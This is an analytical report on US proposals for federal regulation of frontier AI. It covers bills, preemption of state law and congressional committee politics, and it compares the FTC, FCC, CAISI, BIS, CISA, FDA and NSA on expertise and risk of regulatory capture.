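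Keeping stronger state laws is the most consequential change. It would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so Californians would be no worse protected than they are now even if the Commerce office were weak. But many Republicans and AI companies want the bill to set a single national standard, and this change would add federal duties without removing the state ones. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) credits the revised outline to both sponsors, though the revisions came from Trahan's office. Republican votes may depend on whether Obernolte accepts them.

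### Other places to put the power

Proposals for a new AI regulator are older than the FRONTIER Act. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licensing by an independent oversight body. In the previous Congress, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill for an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing services. None of these proposals became law.

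A licensing agency could stop a dangerous model before release, which the FRONTIER Act normally could not. The usual objection is that licenses favor large companies that can afford the lawyers, and it has some merit when the head of a leading company is asking for them. The agency would also start with no staff and no track record. The case for creating one is weaker since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because Congress could probably no longer protect its leaders from dismissal.

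Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give oversight to an existing department, the Department of Energy. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has supercomputers and staff used to handling secrets. Of the bills that place oversight in an existing department, this one comes closest to a licensing system.

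Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October that also rely on federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replied for the Cato Institute that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it preempted state law. Cantwell's principles and another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, are both outlines rather than bills that a committee could vote on. Their strength as law would depend on details settled in drafting, such as what counts as a violation.

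In its March 2026 legislative recommendation, the White House advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-developed standards. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors can argue that Commerce is an existing department, but an under secretary with power to regulate every frontier developer is hard to distinguish from the kind of body the White House opposed.

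| Proposal | Who would oversee developers | Main powers | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Commerce, with CAISI established by statute | Transparency and independent verification | Would stop states from regulating model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Rules for frameworks, licenses for verifiers, emergency orders by the Secretary | Would bar state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |
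| Trahan's revisions (November 2026) | Office of AI Security in Commerce, under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary | Adds corrective orders | Would keep stronger state laws |
| White House recommendation (March 2026) | Existing agencies | Rules by sector and industry-led standards | Would preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions such as child safety |

### How committees shape the choice of agency

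Each committee in Congress oversees particular agencies. Its members write the laws for those agencies and question their officials, and they lose influence if a new power goes to an agency that answers to another committee. A lawmaker who wants a bill to advance therefore has a strong reason to give the new power to an agency that their own committee oversees.

The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and all six sponsors sit on one or both. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would report its emergency orders to Energy and Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee and the two Judiciary Committees. The homeland security, intelligence and armed services committees would have no right to those reports, though they oversee CISA and the NSA, which already work on frontier models.

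Congress also splits jurisdiction over the Commerce Department among several committees. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles NIST, and therefore CAISI, while the Banking Committee handles export controls. In the House, the Science Committee handles NIST and the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls. A bill joining the department's testers to its export enforcers would make sense in principle, but it would need the cooperation of all four committees.

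Some senators want to avoid these fights by creating a select committee, a special panel established by Senate resolution. In September, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed one with power to subpoena AI executives, their communications and their finances, according to Faisal. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the midterms, Senate Democrats took up the idea in a wider argument about how to set rules quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Faisal, citing *The New York Times*, wrote in late November that committees' competing claims were slowing the legislation.

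A select committee could bring together senators who know about export controls, hacking, consumer protection and the military, and could choose an agency without regard to which committee oversees it. But it could send a bill to the full Senate only if the resolution creating it granted that power. Otherwise, it would hold hearings and then hand its ideas back to the committees that had been arguing. Committee chairs would resist granting the power because it would take the subject away from them. Cantwell would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee in January, and she already has her own framework.

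The House has given a panel real power before. In 2002 it set up a select committee to write the law creating the Department of Homeland Security, and the committee combined the recommendations of a dozen standing committees within weeks. But it did not settle who would oversee the new department. Two years later, the 9/11 Commission reported that the department's leaders had to answer to 88 committees and subcommittees. An AI regulator could end up with the same burden.

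### Prospects in 2027

H.R. 9925 does not appear to have had a committee vote, and it will expire with this Congress on January 3. On September 16, supporters from both parties pressed House leaders to act at once, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). By then, the parallel Senate talks were in trouble over disagreements about how far safety rules should go, though the senators' bill was still the most likely to pass that year, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026).

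Democrats will control both chambers from January and will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has asked the candidates for majority leader to put AI safety on the first day's agenda. Trahan will be in the majority on the committee with the strongest claim to jurisdiction over her bill, so her November revisions are a better guide to the next version than the July text.

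Even if Democrats control Congress, they will need Republican votes to pass the bill, either to reach 60 in the Senate or to override a veto by President Trump. Trump has wanted federal preemption since his order of December 2025, and a bill that kept every stronger state law would not provide it. Democrats may have to choose between a national standard that Trump would sign and a federal minimum that lets states go further, which he would not sign.

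They also have reasons to hesitate over a compromise. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary, whom Trump can fire at will, suspend a model, and Trump has publicly attacked one of the leading developers. A friendlier president might take office in 2029, but waiting until then would leave frontier models without a federal overseer for two more years.

The parties might agree on some provisions more easily than on a whole bill. The companies that signed the September accord have already accepted outside audits in principle, and the White House has demanded incident reports since October. A law limited to incident reporting and published frameworks would make existing promises legally binding, and it could pass without settling who may stop a release. The CAISI bill, which Roll Call covered in June, is narrower still. Preemption would probably remain the hardest issue to negotiate,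 because each side would have to give up something it already has or badly wants.

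## Expertise and capture risk compared across agencies

Congress could give an agency legal power over frontier models with a single law, but the agency would still need time to hire people who understand the models. No law can guarantee that the agency will resist pressure from developers or the president. The candidate agencies differ a great deal in both expertise and vulnerability to this pressure.

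### Budgets, staff and access to models

CAISI, the only one of these agencies that exists to study AI models, has by far the smallest budget.

| Agency | Budget (fiscal year) | Staff | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | $383.6 million (2026) | About 1,100 | None, but it can demand documents |
| FCC | $548.8 million (2026) | About 1,400 | None |
| CAISI | About $15 million (2026) | Less than a third of its British counterpart's | By voluntary agreement |
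| BIS | About $235 million (2026) | Fewer than 600 | None of its own |
| CISA | Nearly $3 billion (2025) | About 2,400 at the end of 2025 | Unclear, despite its role in the June 2026 framework |
| FDA | About $7 billion (2025) | About 20,000 before the government announced 3,500 job cuts in 2025 | None, but it reviews medical devices that use AI |

The FTC had about 1,300 employees at the start of 2025. Congress funded about 1,100 for 2026, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the agency asked for 1,183, including 583 for consumer protection, which covers nearly every kind of business. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he needed more money to pay for expensive lawsuits and hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. The FTC has had an Office of Technology since 2023, but it would need many more engineers to judge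 a developer's safety tests.

The FCC's engineers specialize in radio and communications networks. The agency has lost about 30 percent of its staff since 2003, and its 2027 budget request would cut another 110 positions. The agency is also requesting $15 million for a technology project that includes using AI in its own work.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. IFP, a think tank that wants the center to have more money, puts it at $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. That estimate assumes a salary of $195,200,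 the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, but IFP says CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more to compete with industry.

CAISI nevertheless has expertise that the larger agencies lack. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But the British institute seems to get more out of its access to models. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, which outsiders cannot check.

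The other three agencies have technical staff whose skills only partly apply to general-purpose AI models. BIS officials know chips and export licenses. CISA staff know how to defend networks, but the agency lost about 1,000 of its 3,400 employees in 2025. IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview weeks after the release. The FDA has reviewers who evaluate AI in medical devices. In February 2025 it dismissed some of its device reviewers, then within days asked many of them to come back.

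### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company while costing each consumer a few dollars, so only the companies organize. Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks and tighter where trucks threatened the railroads' short-distance business. The same theory underlies the objection that licensing frontier models would favor the largest developers.

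The law professor Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that Congress affects the risk of capture when it decides how many industries an agency will cover. Officials at a single-industry agency deal with the same few companies every day and often look to them for their next job. The agency regulates no other industry that might object if it favors those companies. An agency that covers many industries hears from companies with conflicting interests. If the FTC let a developer mislead its business customers, for example, those customers would complain to the same agency. But a broad agency may pay too little attention to any one industry to understand it. An agency created only for frontier models could focus on them, but it would face a greater risk of capture because it would regulate perhaps half a dozen large developers.

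*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, warns that critics often call a decision captured merely because an industry liked it. It asks critics to say what the public interest required, and to show that the agency moved away from it toward what the industry wanted and that the industry deliberately brought this about. It also notes that industries can capture an agency to weaken rules, as well as to obtain rules that keep rivals out.

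An agency can make decisions that favor industry without being captured. If only the developers know how their models work, officials who want strict rules may still write weak ones. The White House can also push an agency to favor one company or punish another for its own reasons, which becomes capture if companies use the White House to get what they want. Hiring engineers and requiring access to models would make an agency less dependent on developers, but it would not protect the agency's leaders from a president who can probably dismiss them at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

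### The FTC and the FCC

There is little evidence that AI developers have captured the FTC. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion settlement from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr, the maker of a tool that wrote customer reviews, but Ferguson had published his objections more than a year earlier, which suggests the decision reflected his own views rather than lobbying. The consumer group Public Citizen reported in 2019 that 26 of 41 top FTC officials over two decades had worked for technology companies' interests before or after their time at the agency. These ties give officials a motive to go easy on the industry but do not prove that they did.

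In September 2026 Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Stigler's theory supports Ferguson's suspicion, because a joint limit could protect the leading companies from competition. The companies can reasonably answer that none of them wants to slow down alone while its rivals continue. Whoever is right, Ferguson was not repeating the industry's position.

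Ferguson is much less independent of the White House. He is one of four leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The force coordinates with AI companies, including two that the FTC is investigating. Another of its leaders, the federal personnel director Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI. In its budget request, the FTC said it needed the money "to effectively pursue President Trump's agenda."

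The FCC has a longer record of close ties to the companies it regulates. In 2011 Commissioner Meredith Attwell Baker announced she was leaving to work for Comcast, four months after voting to approve its merger with NBCUniversal. In July 2026 ProPublica reported that Commissioner Olivia Trusty had accepted tickets worth more than $12,000 from Paramount to a Kennedy Center gala, which took place five months after she voted to approve Paramount's $8 billion merger with Skydance. Carr accepted such tickets, worth more than $63,000 in total, at least seven times after joining the commission in 2017. An FCC spokesperson said ethics officials had cleared these appearances for years, under presidents of both parties.

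These gifts create an obvious conflict of interest, since the company needed the FCC's approval for another merger. They do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody has shown that the tickets changed a vote. Industry ties are not always decisive. Tom Wheeler led the cable and wireless trade associations before becoming FCC chairman, but in 2015 he adopted net neutrality rules that both industries fought. AI developers need no comparable approval from the FCC today, but if Congress gave the agency power over their models, they would have the same reasons as Paramount to seek its goodwill.

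### CAISI and BIS

CAISI depends on developers for nearly all its information about unreleased American models, and on companies to help build its tests. Scale AI, which published a chemistry benchmark with the center in October, sells data to developers and is partly owned by Meta. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI may want competent testing, but it also benefits from a government tester that cannot punish it.

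People move between CAISI and the developers it tests. Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, and removed him within days. A department official said only that the department had decided to move in another direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic.

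Keeping a former Anthropic employee from judging Anthropic's models could be a sensible precaution, but the White House has not applied such a rule to everyone. Michael Kratsios, its science director, used to be a managing director at Scale AI. In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited him and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, served only a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

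The halt in CAISI's publications also seems to have come from the White House. On June 26, after reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked them to let it publish its research. The letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), was addressed to Kratsios and Cairncross, with only a copy to Lutnick, the center's nominal superior. Withholding the research spares American developers bad publicity, but it also hides the flaws in Chinese models that CAISI had been publicizing. There is no public evidence that developers asked for the halt.

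The clearest evidence of White House pressure at BIS is an export control decision from June 2026. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Lutnick signed a letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic and led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. The letter is probably the demand that the Congressional Research Service mentioned in July without identifying its legal basis. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that might extend to other developers.

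The decision hurt Anthropic, a leading developer, so Anthropic had clearly not captured the department. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, Cabinet members and several business leaders. CAISI tested the model days before the takedown, but its findings seem to have had little effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) emphasizes personal clashes between the company and officials, though a White House official said "our hands were tied." A rival developer might have gained from the takedown, but neither account shows that a rival caused it.

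BIS also has a standing conflict of interest because its parent department promotes exports. The alleged failure to act on chip smuggling would be evidence of capture only if someone showed that exporters had caused it.

### CISA, the FDA and the NSA

CISA has little power over AI developers, so they have little reason to capture it, but it is vulnerable to political pressure. Trump fired its first director, Christopher Krebs, in 2020 for rejecting claims of election fraud, and in April 2025 he ordered an investigation of Krebs. The large staff cuts followed, also under Trump.

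The FDA gets nearly half of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates. Congress sets the terms of the fees, and a company cannot withhold them because it dislikes a decision, but the FDA negotiates review deadlines with industry every five years. Of the cancer drug reviewers in a 2016 study in the medical journal *BMJ* who left the agency, more than half went on to work or consult for drug companies. AI developers do not yet have this kind of relationship with the FDA, but they would start to pay the same fees and hire the same former reviewers if their health chatbots came under the device rules.

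The NSA has the strongest expertise in hacking and little reason to fear the developers. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake.

### Lobbying and campaign money

In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These totals cover all subjects, and companies do not have to say how much they spent on each agency. Companies report every quarter, so complete totals for 2026 will not be available until late January 2027.

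AI companies and their investors have put far more into elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to Trump's main super PAC. This money supports the politicians who decide what powers an agency will have, and an industry doesn't need to capture an agency if it can persuade Congress to give that agency no power over it.

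### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire private verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. The history of credit rating agencies shows why it matters who pays the verifier. Moody's and Standard & Poor's originally sold their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers, and that the gap closed after Standard & Poor's started charging them too.

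The same system contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. A few investment banks gave the rating agencies much of their mortgage-securities business and could take a deal to whichever one promised a better grade. According to the federal commission that investigated the crisis, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad models of the housing market also contributed to the failure, but AI verifiers would have even fewer clients than the rating agencies did, and losing one could put a verifier out of business.

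Aircraft certification shows the risk of a regulator relying on a company it oversees for expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the checking of Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX, its staff did not fully understand a new flight control system that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

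The FAA's practice of delegating certification work to manufacturers had worked well for decades before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and American airlines have an excellent safety record. The FAA could also ground the plane, which it did after the second crash. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would work for outside organizations, and the developer could not edit their findings before the Commerce Department saw them. The department would still need its own experts to recognize a poor report.

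Changing how auditors are paid can improve their work. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Commerce could collect fees from developers and assign the verifiers itself.

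The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's tests of frontier models. The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so they would not rely on developers' money. But they rely on the agencies that sponsor them, including the Defense Department, so they might hesitate to criticize the NSA, which is part of that department.

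The administration is considering a looser arrangement. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the SEC, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers. The SEC must approve most of that body's rules and can overturn its penalties, which include expelling brokers from the industry. No statute gives any agency similar control over a self-regulatory body for AI.

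### Research on capture in AI policy

Most research on capture in AI policy relies on interviews and documents rather than on agency decisions. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering attention toward some risks and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that emphasized the wrong goals.

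The interviews show how capture might happen but do not measure how often it does. The best-documented attempts at capture concern legislation. In 2023 *Time* obtained a paper in which OpenAI urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament then approved took a similar position. Many companies lobbied for this, so OpenAI's own effect is uncertain. Researchers have less to study in the United States because agencies have made few binding decisions about AI models.

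### Ratings

The ratings below describe the agencies as of December 2026. Industry capture here means the risk that AI developers would sway an agency's decisions if Congress gave it power over their models.

| Agency | Expertise | Risk of industry capture | White House pressure | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Low | Low to medium | High | Covers many industries and is investigating developers, but has few engineers, and its chairman helps lead a White House task force |
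| FCC | Low | Medium to high | High | Knows networks, not models; commissioners have accepted gifts from a company with business before them |
| CAISI | High, but with few staff | High | High | Strong researchers who need developers' permission to test unreleased models; White House officials help manage it |
| BIS | Medium on chips, low on models | Medium to high | High | Belongs to a department that promotes exports; advisers shaped its action against Anthropic |
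| CISA | Medium on cyber defense | Low | High | Has little power worth capturing and has lost nearly a third of its staff |
| FDA | High on medical uses, low on models | Medium | Medium | Experienced reviewers, but industry fees supply nearly half its budget and many reviewers later work for industry |
| NSA | High on hacking, lower on other risks | Low to medium | High | Can build tests that developers cannot see, but wants to use their models, and outsiders cannot check its judgments |
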